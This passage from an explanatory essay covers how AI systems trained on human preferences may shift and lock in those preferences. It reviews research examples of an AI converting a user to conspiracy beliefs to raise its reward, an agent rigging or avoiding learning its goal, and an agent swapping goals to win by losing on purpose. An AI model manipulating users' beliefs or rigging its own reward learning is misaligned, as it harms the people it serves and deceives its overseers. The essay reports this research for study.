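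In a summary for general readers, Qiu and colleagues wrote that the findings suggest chatbots "could be subtly making our collective thoughts more uniform over time". In the paper itself, they are more cautious, describing the results as early-stage evidence and saying they are not certain why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, run by companies on their own chatbots or by outside researchers using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. The 2026 papers by Tomašev, Acemoglu and their colleagues extend the theory but do not test the WildChat result on new data.

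### Where the model fits moral questions badly

Many people doubt that there is a fact about what the daughter owes her father. If there is none, the claim that the group must lock in a false belief fails, but part of the result still holds. The two equations for confidence do not contain the right answer, so above the threshold people still become more and more certain, and later experience still stops counting. Qiu and colleagues treat convergence as a danger where there is no objective truth, and give slavery and racism as examples of harmful beliefs that a population might settle on.

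The model also gives everyone the same right answer. If a daughter in Lagos and a daughter in Stockholm have different duties because their countries offer different kinds of care, pooling their judgments produces an answer that suits neither. Tomašev and colleagues show a related effect without AI. When social influence is strong enough, two communities whose circumstances call for opposite values both end up with values in between.

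Dissent makes lock-in less likely than the basic model suggests. The model assumes that everyone gives the AI some credit, but people who ignore chatbots add nothing to the sum that determines whether echoes grow. In the 0.11 case, if 33 of the 100 people ignored the AI, the product would fall from 1.21 to 0.81. Those 33 would also keep supplying judgments that the AI had not influenced. Independent checking helps too, though Qiu and colleagues leave open how fact-checking and AI abilities that do not come from human opinion would interact with the loop.

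Conversation between people, by contrast, makes lock-in easier in these equations. Suppose each person also accepts a tenth of the confidence of each of five friends, and counts their views as independent. The threshold for the AI loop then falls from 1 to 0.5, because friends also reinforce one another's opinions. People who did this with 11 friends would lock in without any AI.

That prediction is hard to reconcile with history. People have always talked about their parents, marriages and neighbours, yet Korean opinion on eldercare reversed within about a decade, and many Americans changed their minds about gay relations. People must discount repeated opinions more than the model allows, or respond to pressures it leaves out. Newcomers also matter, because the model's population never changes, while a real one keeps gaining young people who have not yet built up any confidence in their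 opinions. A chatbot loop could still be harmful, because a person can often tell that two friends got an opinion from the same newspaper, but cannot easily tell how much of a chatbot's advice came from people like themselves.

AI models may also be able to avoid double counting. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models reports about a yes-or-no question. Some reports contained new observations, others only repeated earlier ones, and the text stated which report came from which. After eight repeats of old evidence, a version of Qwen3-4B with ordinary training had shifted its answer by about 1.0 on the scale of Bradley-Terry gaps, enough to raise 50 per cent confidence to 73. Extra training to ignore repeats and respond to new evidence cut the shift to 0.09. This training also helped in a simulated loop where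 greater confidence from the model led more people to repeat its claims back to it.

The training relied on labels that identified the source of each report, and Huang and colleagues treat working out the source as a separate problem. Moral ratings do not come with such labels, and a rater who has both cared for a parent and talked to a chatbot might not be able to say which experience changed their mind.

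## Which date's values the model should serve

Even if every rater could identify exactly which of their opinions came from a chatbot, the developer would still have to decide whether the model should serve a rater's earlier or current opinions. The usual training methods skip this decision because they assume that each person has one fixed set of preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and compares eight ways of making the choice.

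### One man, two sets of scores

To train an AI that acts over time, researchers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process. A reward function scores each step the AI takes, and training looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with one for each state of mind the person might be in, and the AI's actions can change that state.

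In their main example, an AI system chooses at each step whether to show a man called Bob a conspiracy theory. Showing him one makes or keeps him a believer, while doing nothing lets him stay a sceptic or become one again. Bob scores these actions differently as a sceptic than as a believer.

| | AI shows a conspiracy theory | AI does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as a sceptic | −100 | +10 |
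| Bob as a believer | +100 | −100 |

The sceptical Bob would also not want to see this material even if he came to believe it, and the believing Bob would want to keep seeing it even if he lost his belief. No behaviour scores highest with both, so somebody has to decide whose scores count.

Suppose the AI acts for ten steps and Bob scores each step as it happens. Doing nothing earns 10 points a step, or 100 in total. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 at the first, while he is still a sceptic, and 100 at each of the other nine, for a total of 800. An AI trained to maximise this total will convert him. The incentive depends on how many steps the training counts. Over two steps, showing him the theories earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the AI leaves him alone. Over three steps, showing him the theories earns 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so the AI converts him.

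Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences gives the opposite result if he starts as a sceptic. Ten pushes now earn −1,000, so the AI does nothing. But if he was already a believer when someone recorded his preferences, pushing earns 1,000 and doing nothing earns −1,000. If he then lost his belief halfway through, the AI would push him back into it, even though he would object by then. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It resembles value lock-in but concerns one person using one system.

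Asking Bob to score everything at the end gives the AI an even stronger incentive to push him to change his mind. Once converted, Bob gives all ten steps 100 points, including the first, which he objected to at the time. Because his earlier objection no longer lowers the AI's score, even with only one step the AI gets 100 points by converting him, compared with 10 if it doesn't.

Someone could reply that if the scores are right, converting Bob is good for him, since he ends up with 800 points instead of 100. Carroll and colleagues answer that this calculation assumes the scores from two states of mind are on the same scale, which is contested. The calculation would also invite tactical voting. To stop the AI over ten steps, the sceptic would have to score the first push below −800. The believer could then raise his own scores to cancel the change, and neither would have a reason to stop.

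### What each kind of data rewards

Carroll and colleagues model one person, but they suggest that the same mathematics could describe the pooled preferences of a changing society. If so, training on frozen data resembles scoring the AI by people's initial preferences. The AI gains nothing by changing what people want, but it also serves preferences that recommender feeds or other influences had already shaped, so raters from 2019 are not an exact match for the sceptical Bob.

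Refreshing can resemble either of the other two schemes, real-time reward or final reward. Recommender systems that learn to maximise a user's clicks over time use something close to real-time reward, in which each step gets the person's score at that moment. Ordinary chatbot training is closer to final reward, in which the person judges everything at the end, because a rater compares answers after reading them. An answer that flatters the rater or hides its faults can win such a comparison.

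Yearly refreshing is a milder case. The reward model stays fixed until the next round, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for changing next year's raters, and any influence it has on them is a side effect. Each round is then an initial-reward problem that starts from the opinions people hold by then. Carroll and colleagues warn that retraining may not free someone who is already locked in, because Bob, now a believer, will ask for more. A developer could also accidentally restore the incentive to influence users by keeping whichever version of the chatbot next year's users like best, since this rewards versions that have changed those users' tastes.

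The table lists all eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, and what each implies if Bob starts as a sceptic.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Bob at each step | The AI converts him | Influence pays if its benefits come later |
| Final reward | Bob at the end | The AI converts him | Earlier objections count for nothing |
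| Initial reward | Bob at the start | The AI leaves him alone | Locks in whatever state he started in |
| Natural-shift reward | Bob as he would have been without the AI | The AI leaves him alone | Gives up improvements the AI could bring, and can still push people |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob at each step, but the AI may not alter how his preferences develop | The AI leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |
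| Myopic reward | Bob now, counting one step only | The AI leaves him alone | Keeps feeding a believer, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of Bob that the developer selects | Depends on the version | Somebody has to select it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of Bob | The AI leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Myopic reward, which counts only the next step, removes the AI's incentive to convert the sceptic but creates other problems. A misleading headline wins a click now but loses trust later, so an AI that ignores the later loss will use it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring training that counts more steps.

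Natural-shift reward seems to suit moral change best because it lets a person's values develop as they would have without the AI, but it can still lead to bad outcomes. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet but has never tried it and would dislike the life. Without an AI, he would keep both the ambition and his present job. An AI that scores its actions by those natural preferences will push him into poetry, where he will be unhappy.

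The unambiguous-desirability option avoids choosing between the versions of a person. The AI may do something only if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as doing nothing. Among the behaviours that pass, it picks one that no other can improve on under one reward function without scoring lower under another. For Bob, a single push fails, because the sceptic gives it −100 instead of 10. In the daughter's case, a list of the care available to her father might pass, since people on both sides could welcome it. Advice to take him in or to refuse would fail if some people could come to object to it.

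With privileged reward, the developer decides which state of mind to trust. That works well if the decision is right, but Carroll and colleagues show why the scores alone cannot settle it. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, so a formula that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob.

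Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either permit unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny invented worlds, which prove that each failure is possible but don't show how often it would happen with real people. However, they also assume that the AI already knows every set of preferences a person might have. The task is harder for a real developer, who has to find those preferences out.

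### Choosing whom to ask

When an AI finds out what people want, it has another opportunity to influence the result. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal while it is already acting. In its running example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so a child with that goal earns 10 points, and a child who aims to be a doctor earns 1.

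Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the most points asks the mother. The child seems to be learning its goal but has in effect chosen it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the learner's own behaviour changes which goal it can expect to end up with. The learner may even accept a certain loss to rig the process. If asking the mother loses the child one point whichever career it pursues, the child still asks her, because it ends up with 9 points instead of 1.

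In an uninfluenceable learning process, the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot change. For example, if a child knows that their parents agree but doesn't know what they think, asking either parent reveals the answer.

A process can also be open to manipulation even if it is unriggable, meaning that the learner cannot change the goal it should expect on average. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and its goal is to win with that colour. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns its reward if its opponent wins. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, but the agent can now succeed by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning. A developer who checked only that average ratings had stayed the same from one round to the next could miss this kind of manipulation.

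An agent can also score higher by avoiding learning. Armstrong and colleagues put the child's choice into a small simulated grid, with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. Both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked one of them. It learned to go straight for the money without asking, which gave it an apparent score of 4.9 but only −0.1 when judged by the goal the parents would have named. Similarly, a company with frozen data could have a reason not to collect new ratings if its model does well on the old ones and would do worse on new ones.

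### What people would have valued without AI

Armstrong and colleagues propose a repair that can make any learning process uninfluenceable, and they explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago cannot change its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward and put it inside. The repair is to tell the agent to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write a message, but it would learn nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

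The agent can influence refreshed data, just as it can change the envelope still within its reach, but it can't alter frozen data, which are like the envelope from an hour ago. Like natural-shift reward, the repaired instruction has the agent serve the values people would have reached without it.

Suppose two of the five raters in 100 who switched to answer A (the daughter may refuse) after talking with a chatbot would have switched anyway, perhaps after watching a friend care for a parent. Counting only those two switches, 72 raters would choose A, and the Bradley-Terry gap would be 0.94, between the 0.85 of the frozen data and the 1.10 of the refreshed data.

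Pre-AI data are a real sample from a world without chatbots, but only up to the date collection stopped. Nobody can collect the ratings that the same people would have given in 2026 if chatbots had never existed, so a developer would have to estimate them.

The estimate also depends on what "without the AI" means. In the grid experiments, Armstrong and colleagues had to specify what the agent would do by default. They chose going to the mother, which made her answer the correct one. If the default had been asking the father, his answer would have been correct. For moral ratings, the comparison could be a world without one company's chatbot, where people would still get similar advice from its rivals, or a world with no chatbots at all. A world with no chatbots would also differ from ours in many other ways that can affect moral opinions, such as which jobs people do and what they read.

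Armstrong and colleagues point out that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To make the process uninfluenceable, a developer has to settle a great deal in advance and can't simply step in later if the result turns out badly.

### Reasons to count AI influence

Filtering out the AI's influence would also discard anything people had learned from it. A rater might at first believe that the daughter must take her father in. She then asks a chatbot what looking after someone with advanced dementia involves, learns that the father may need watching day and night, and decides that the daughter may refuse. If a friend who is a nurse had told her the same thing, the developer would have treated her new answer as ordinary moral change.

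Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives a simple case in which the better-informed preference should take priority. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. An old moral rating can similarly fail to reflect what the rater wanted if the rater lacked a fact that a chatbot could have supplied.

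Yudkowsky also worries about fixing today's moral views in place. He points out that many people remember racially segregated buses, and asks whether our common practices will look as bad to people a few years from now. He was writing about a hypothetical AI far more powerful than any chatbot, but the worry applies to any widely used model that keeps repeating moral judgments from a single year.

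Philosophers have also asked whether a person's past wishes still give them reasons to act. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that he has spent fifty years trying to save Venice and paying into a fund for the city, wanting it saved even if he one day stopped caring about it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring. If every desire in his life counted equally, whatever its date, the desires of those fifty years might outweigh those of the few he has left, making it irrational for him to stop paying. Parfit finds this implausible.

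Parfit argues that people can reasonably ignore an old desire when they lost it by changing their minds about what is worth wanting, since the desire depended on a value judgment they now reject. Moral ratings also depend on value judgments, so a rater who now rejects an answer they gave in 2019 has a good reason to want the developer to discard it. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case for the broader claim that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about.

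Even if Parfit is right, his argument applies only to people who have changed their minds. When opinion shifts because older people die, as it partly did on marijuana in the United States, those people never rejected their judgments. Parfit considers the view that a dying person's wishes still count after death because the person never gave them up. A developer could still set the older judgments aside because the model has to serve the living, but that is a separate argument that needs its own defence.

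### Why approval afterwards is not enough

Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he is glad that the AI showed them to him. His approval results from the influence, so it cannot show that the influence was good for him. The same problem arises with raters. The people Teng and colleagues' chatbot steered would probably have stood by their new ratings if a developer had asked them.

Parfit allows for such cases, noting that we regard a minority of our changes of mind as corruption. He mentions poets who make a worse selection of their poems for each new edition, though they presumably prefer the newer selection.

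Parfit also discusses a young man who values risk and spontaneity but expects to care about wealth and security in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man need not give those future values equal weight if he now finds them worthless. By the same reasoning, the raters of 2019 and 2026 can each reject the other group's judgments. Parfit's rule is that people should give priority to the values they hold at the time, so a developer with both sets of ratings cannot use it to choose between them.

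A developer who cannot decide might weight all dates equally. Parfit takes this idea seriously for one person's values over time, but he points out that the same doubt supports giving equal weight to everyone who is as likely to be right. The result would also depend arbitrarily on how many surveys came from each period. On the Korean figures, about 32 per cent of respondents in 2007 and 70 per cent now would choose answer A, so equal weights give 51 per cent. If the developer added a second survey from around 2007 with the same result, the average would fall to 45 per cent, and training would favour telling the daughter to take her father in.

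Ammann (2023), in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, focuses on how a value changed rather than on its date. On this view, an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones, so refreshing preference data without checks and freezing it permanently can both be wrong.

Suppose someone suspects they are missing something in jazz, goes to concerts for several weeks and comes to love it. That is a legitimate change. If a cult had used psychological pressure and drugs to make them love jazz, the change would be illegitimate. For Ammann, the main difference is how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. A change that happens because a recommender system gradually fills someone's feed with jazz falls somewhere in between.

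A rater who asks a chatbot for the arguments on both sides of the daughter's question resembles the concert-goer. Teng and colleagues' participants did not know that the chatbot was trying to move their ratings, so their change was less legitimate, though far milder than the changes a cult produces. The chatbots in *Deflecting the Value Compass* are harder to classify because they recommended nothing but still briefly shifted people's priorities.

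This standard has drawbacks. A button that made everyone peaceful overnight would fail it, even if everyone was glad afterwards. Much ordinary moral change would also fail a strict version, because children do not choose their upbringing and adults often pick up new friends' views without deciding to. A developer who applied the standard only to chatbots would be holding them to a rule that most human influence does not meet. The standard is also hard to apply to preference data, which record a rater's choice but not how the rater reached it.

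Yudkowsky proposes that an AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agree. This proposal, which he calls "coherent extrapolated volition", relies on neither the earlier person's values nor the later person's. He calls how hard a conclusion would be to explain to the person as they are now its "distance". Fred would accept box B immediately, so the distance is short, while a long-distance conclusion would be incomprehensible to him. Yudkowsky thinks people who help one another should stay at short distances, and should stop if the other person has heard the argument and still disagrees.

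The short-distance rule suggests a test for AI influence. A developer could write out the argument that changed a rater's mind and show it, alongside the best opposing argument, to people who rarely use chatbots. If many of them also changed their answers, the rater had probably learned something. If few did, the original change may have depended on the chatbot's manner or the hours the rater had spent with it. The test is imperfect because the argument still came from an AI, and a persuasive argument can be wrong.

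Full extrapolation has deeper problems. Yudkowsky concedes that the programmers' starting point has a large effect and that different starting definitions might lead to different final answers. So an AI that extrapolated from the values of Koreans in 2007 might reach a different conclusion about the daughter than one that started from those of Koreans in 2026. Carroll and colleagues treat full extrapolation as a form of privileged reward and doubt that anyone could ever be in the ideal state of mind it requires.

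Because distant extrapolations are uncertain, Yudkowsky would give them more power to prevent an action than to demand one. A developer could treat possible AI influence on ratings the same way, letting a recent shift make the model more cautious before letting it change the model's recommendation. If recent raters had moved towards answer A, the model would stop telling a daughter that she must take her father in, but it would set out both views rather than yet tell her that she may refuse. Her brothers might object that this already favours her, since the old advice supported their position.

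## Learning the direction of moral change from historical text

Frozen and refreshed data both tie a model to the opinions of some date. A developer could instead study how opinions have changed and train the model on a forecast. A forecast made only from records that predate chatbots would be as free of their influence as frozen data, and it would still allow for later changes in opinion. But the forecast could be wrong. For example, extending the trend in Gallup's figures on gay relations to 2026 would have been less accurate than keeping the 2022 figure.

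In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed this kind of training, which they call "progress alignment", and built a collection of texts, models and tests for trying it out. Tianyi Qiu also led the later lock-in paper, and both papers address the risk of value lock-in.

### Nine centuries as nine steps

The collection holds 38 GB of text dated from 1221 to 2022. For each century from the 13th to the 21st, the researchers further trained 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3 on that century's text, producing 18 historical models. They then taught the models to follow instructions, using about 3,000 conversations that GPT-4 had judged to be neutral and not tied to any period. Each model stands in for the people of its century.

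To compare models' values, the researchers asked each model 5,104 questions and reduced its answers to 19 numbers. In one question, a student has missed a graded assignment and can either accept the consequences or invent a family tragedy as an excuse. Some of the numbers measure how strongly the model favours moral rules such as not deceiving people, and others measure its general worldview. Two models are considered similar if their 19 numbers have a high cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists are in the same proportions.

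Cosine similarity can be high here even when an AI's priorities differ greatly from a century's, because the numbers being compared are built from probabilities and are never negative. With only two such numbers, suppose a century's model scores 0.7 on loyalty and 0.3 on fairness. An AI with no preference, scoring 0.5 on each, has a similarity of 0.93 to that model, and an AI with the two scores reversed has a similarity of 0.72.

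ProgressGym treats each century as one time step and sets three tasks. In PG-Follow, the AI trains on ratings from a model of each century's people in turn and is scored on how closely it resembles that human model. PG-Predict uses the same ratings but gives extra credit for resembling the human models of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the AI also influences the simulated people. At each step, the program trains a copy of the human model on the next century's answers and then on the AI's answers, and checks how closely the simulated people follow real history.

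PG-Coevolve is the task closest to the feedback loop in refreshed data, but it covers only half of that loop. In the published pseudocode, the AI always learns from the original historical models, not from the simulated people it has influenced. The AI's leanings can therefore change people, but the task leaves out the step that makes refreshing circular, in which those leanings return to the AI as fresh ratings.

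### One forecast, worked through

The researchers tested two kinds of training rule:

following: new model = train(starting model, this century's ratings)

extrapolating: new model = train(starting model, forecast of the ratings K centuries ahead)

The paper's term for following moral change is "lifelong" alignment. Each step starts from either the previous step's model (the "iterative" variant) or the original model (the "independent" variant). Training then uses a standard method, either a reward model, which the paper calls RLHF, or DPO directly on the preference pairs.

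The forecast works on one pair of answers at a time. Suppose a pair contains the two answers to the daughter's question, and write +1 for a century whose model prefers A (she may refuse to take her father in) and −1 for one whose model prefers B (she must take him in). The program fits a curve through the most recent values and extends it. The researchers tested a first-order forecast one century ahead and a second-order forecast two centuries ahead. If y₃ is the current century's value, and y₂ and y₁ are the values one and two centuries earlier, the formulas are:

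first-order forecast = 2y₃ − y₂

second-order forecast = 6y₃ − 8y₂ + 3y₁

The forecast's sign gives the predicted answer, and the forecast's size sets how many copies of the pair go into the training data, up to five. A forecast of 3 adds three copies.

| Preferred answer in the last three centuries | First-order forecast | Second-order forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, A, A | +1 | +1 |
| B, B, A | +3 | +11 |
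| B, A, A | +1 | −5 |
| A, B, A | +3 | +17 |

In the third row, people preferred B, then switched to A and still preferred A a century later, yet the second-order forecast is a strong return to B. The curve through −1, +1 and +1 has already passed its peak, so it bends back down. If the pair concerned slavery, and the preferred answers in the three centuries were "acceptable", "wrong" and "wrong", the AI would train on five copies of "acceptable". The method has a different problem in the last row, where a pair on which the historical models' preferences fluctuate, perhaps only because of noise, gets the maximum weight.

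These figures depend on the meaning of "order", which the paper uses inconsistently. The main text defines an order-M forecast as one whose M-th differences are zero, which makes a second-order forecast a straight line and changes the third row to 3 × 1 − 2 × 1 = +1. The theorem in the appendix instead fits a curve of degree M through M + 1 centuries, which gives the formulas above. A footnote that treats following as order zero fits the theorem's definition. The different scores for first-order extrapolation and following also fit it, since they would be the same method under the main text's definition, but chance differences between training runs could also explain the gap.

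The method cannot predict a new answer under either reading. Under the main text's definition, both forecasts always keep the current answer and change only its weight. Under the theorem, the only change a forecast can predict is a return to an answer that people held before. This happens because the method codes ratings as +1 or −1, which hides a gradual shift until the majority flips. The share of raters choosing each answer would give more information. In the Korean surveys, the Bradley-Terry gap went from −0.77 in 2007 to +0.84 about two decades later. A straight line would take it to +2.45 in another two decades, with 92 per cent choosing A, though this forecast rests on only two points.

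### What the scores support

Where the researchers ran both the iterative and independent variants, the table gives the better score. A perfect score is 8 for PG-Follow and 45 for the other tasks.

| Method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Co-evolve, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following | 4.28 | 7.03 | 23.25 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.24 | 6.95 | 27.16 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
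| Second-order extrapolation | 6.75 | 6.68 | 29.49 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Extrapolation helped with RLHF, but probably not because it forecast well, since it raised the score even on PG-Follow, where the goal is to match the present. Qiu and colleagues suggest that second-order extrapolation was more stable. Repeated training sometimes destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, and the first two tasks counted each such breakdown as zero, so a method that broke fewer models would score higher without predicting anything. The iterative version of first-order extrapolation with RLHF scored only 0.58 out of 8 on PG-Follow. On PG-Coevolve with RLHF, both kinds of extrapolation broke the model so badly that they have no score, while following scored 38.65.

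Results were steadier with DPO, and following was slightly ahead on the first two tasks. Its lead over second-order extrapolation on PG-Follow was 0.36, or about 0.04 in average cosine similarity, which is small for such a lenient measure. Second-order extrapolation did better on PG-Coevolve with DPO, but its score of 38.96 was barely above what following achieved with RLHF. First-order extrapolation was not the best method in any column.

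The published table has one score for each combination and no margins of error. Because of cost, the researchers ran the tests only on the 8-billion-parameter models, and they call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive". The scores mainly show that DPO withstood repeated retraining better than RLHF in this setting, not that a model can learn the direction of moral change from history.

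### Whether later means better

PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve also build a premise about history into their scoring, which favors models that resemble later centuries. For each century, the program takes the model's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up these values. With three centuries, a model with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, from earliest to latest, scores 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.1. A model with 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, because the century it most resembles is the latest.

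The same test, built in 1750, would have rewarded an AI for accepting the Atlantic slave trade, which had been growing for two centuries. Qiu and colleagues say they make no assumption about which direction is progress. That keeps their own moral opinions out of the score, but it means whatever came later counts as progress. A developer who adopts the method is forecasting moral change and needs another standard to judge whether the change is an improvement.

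The developer also can't settle this by asking people whether morals have improved. In repeated surveys, people's ratings of the morals of their own time have stayed fairly level, but psychologists have found that people generally think earlier generations were kinder and more honest than people today. Raters who share this belief would mark much of recent history as moral decline.

The method also has a limit that better scoring would not remove. The models for all nine centuries have to rate the same pairs of answers, so the researchers discarded questions that refer to a particular period. This rules out a question about leaving a father with an AI companion. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that extending a trend cannot produce a new moral concept, and they suggest that AI systems might help by reasoning about moral philosophy. That would bring the proposal closer to Yudkowsky's extrapolated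 volition.

### Whose words the century models learned

The texts come from four archives. Based on the number of documents in each and their average length, more than two-thirds of the text comes from Pile of Law, a collection of legal and administrative documents that also includes letters of the American founders. Most of the rest comes from early printed English books and scans from the Library of Congress. English accounts for 99.94 per cent of the documents, so the "millennium of moral progress" in the paper's title is mainly that of people who published, judged or legislated in English.

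The mix of sources also changes over time. Early English Books Online covers works printed up to about 1700, while the legal collection is mostly much more recent. To measure how religious the texts were in each century, the researchers had GPT-4 score a sample and trained a smaller program to score the rest. Religion peaked in the 16th century and fell steeply after the 17th. Part of that fall may be real, but a corpus that moves from devotional books to court records would show a fall even if nobody's faith had changed. The smaller program was also poor at recognising religion in recent text, and for the 21st century its predictions were worse than giving every text the average score.

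Before training the historical models on the texts, the researchers passed every text through Mistral-7B, a language model from 2023, to repair scanning errors. Its instructions also told it to turn old or foreign wording into modern English. A devotional passage from 1491 now reads like a recent paraphrase. A work about Saint Francis, filed under 1269, opens with a modern transcriber's note explaining how the file marks italics.

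The largest difficulty is that the starting model, Llama 3, learned mostly from modern text. Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), mostly from the modern web. The whole historical collection has roughly nine billion tokens, less than a thousandth as many, and each century's model was trained on only its share. Asked how God and the king are related, the 13th-century model answered that the king is often considered God's appointee "in many monarchies". A subject of Henry III would be unlikely to answer like an outsider comparing systems of government.

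Qiu and colleagues compared their nine models and found that similarity in general views of the world tended to fall as the distance between centuries grew. Similarity on basic moral rules stayed high throughout, which they interpret as a sign that some parts of morality have been stable. But the same pattern would appear if all nine models had inherited the same modern moral habits, and the researchers list the models' limited ability to reflect historical values as a weakness.

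### Models that start from old text

The way around this problem is to train a model from nothing on old text. Several teams did so in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B (several versions) | 1913 to 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
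| Lüshi-1840 (classical Chinese) | 1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters |
| Wieszcz-XIX (Polish) | 1918 | up to 349 million | about 3.1 billion words |

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) call these "vintage" models in *Introducing talkie*. Historians as well as engineers are interested in them. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who are on the team behind Ranke-4B, describe a workshop in Zurich that brought together researchers from both fields.

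Training a model from scratch keeps out modern opinions only if the training text is old, and old documents can contain later additions. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, had to strip library stamps, catalogue numbers and editors' credits from the books used to train TypewriterLM. They also point out that Talkie, whose training text should end in 1930, can name the American president of 1936.

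The dates assigned to historical texts can be wrong. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) initially dated each Chinese book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty, so his collected works entered a corpus that was supposed to end in 1840. Liu rebuilt the corpus, searched it with markers that the cleaning had not used, and found that one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by an editor working in 1924. Tests on the finished model did not reveal these later notes, although they showed that the model predicted events after 1840 less well than earlier ones.

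Catalogues can be just as unreliable. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, found 13 scans of modern editions among the Polish texts, none of which the archive's date field had flagged. Scanning errors can also make old texts look modern. In one encyclopedia the software had read 1289 as 1989, so a simple filter for modern dates would have discarded a genuine 19th-century work. Kocur estimates that between 0.04 and 0.38 per cent of the cleaned text is still later than 1918.

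Traces of later writing in historical text matter more for forecasting moral change than for imitating old prose. If a model trained on early text seems to predict a later moral view, the reason may only be that its training data included a later editor's preface.

Post-training can also introduce modern attitudes, because the example answers usually come from living people or current chatbots. Luo and colleagues limited this by building every example answer from words in a pre-1913 source, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". However, a current Claude model wrote the questions for their small hand-checked set. Excluding modern text also made TypewriterLM less capable. On a test of choosing the sensible ending to an everyday description, it scored 36 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing and 66 per cent for a modern model about half its size.

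### The values these models show

The most direct measurement is in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which compares Talkie with GPT-5.5. The researchers turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. They had each model complete each sentence 25 times with a verdict and a reason, then chose one typical completion per model for each sentence. The models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the 12. In Talkie's completions, spanking a misbehaving child was justifiable, and marriage between people of different races was unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

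The contrast is partly a result of the method. The researchers chose morally contested questions, including some they picked because opinion on them had moved a long way. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of its first 300 answers, so the researchers made it choose between two verdicts.

They also checked Talkie against the oldest Gallup results for eight of the questions, and the direction matched on five. Random guessing would match on five or more about 36 per cent of the time. Gallup first asked these questions between the mid-1930s and 1969, so some mismatches may reflect real change after 1930. Talkie's answers plainly reflect an older outlook than GPT-5.5's, but this check cannot establish that they reflect the outlook of 1930.

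Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements. A faithful record of the time would contain these prejudices, and they are one reason to use such models to measure change rather than to give advice.

None of these models represents everyone who was alive at the time. Yakura and colleagues describe Talkie as an extension of what people wrote and libraries preserved, which favours the literate and well connected. In TypewriterLM's corpus, books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 per cent of the tokens, while records of trials at the Old Bailey in London, where servants and labourers gave evidence, make up 0.07 per cent. On the daughter's question, the training data of a model with a 1913 cutoff will include many sermons and novels about filial duty, but very little by daughters who nursed their fathers and resented it.

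A historical model can still be useful to people who think about moral change. Yakura and colleagues had 240 British and American adults spend about 20 minutes predicting and questioning the verdicts of either Talkie or GPT-5.5. Beforehand, both groups thought that people a century ago had cared more about being kind and honest than people do today. This gap closed from −0.80 to +0.07 on a seven-point scale in the Talkie group but hardly moved in the GPT-5.5 group. The Talkie group showed little sign of reconsidering their own values. The researchers measured the effect only minutes later. The Talkie group also knew that their model came from the past, which may explain part of the result.

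### Tracing change through words

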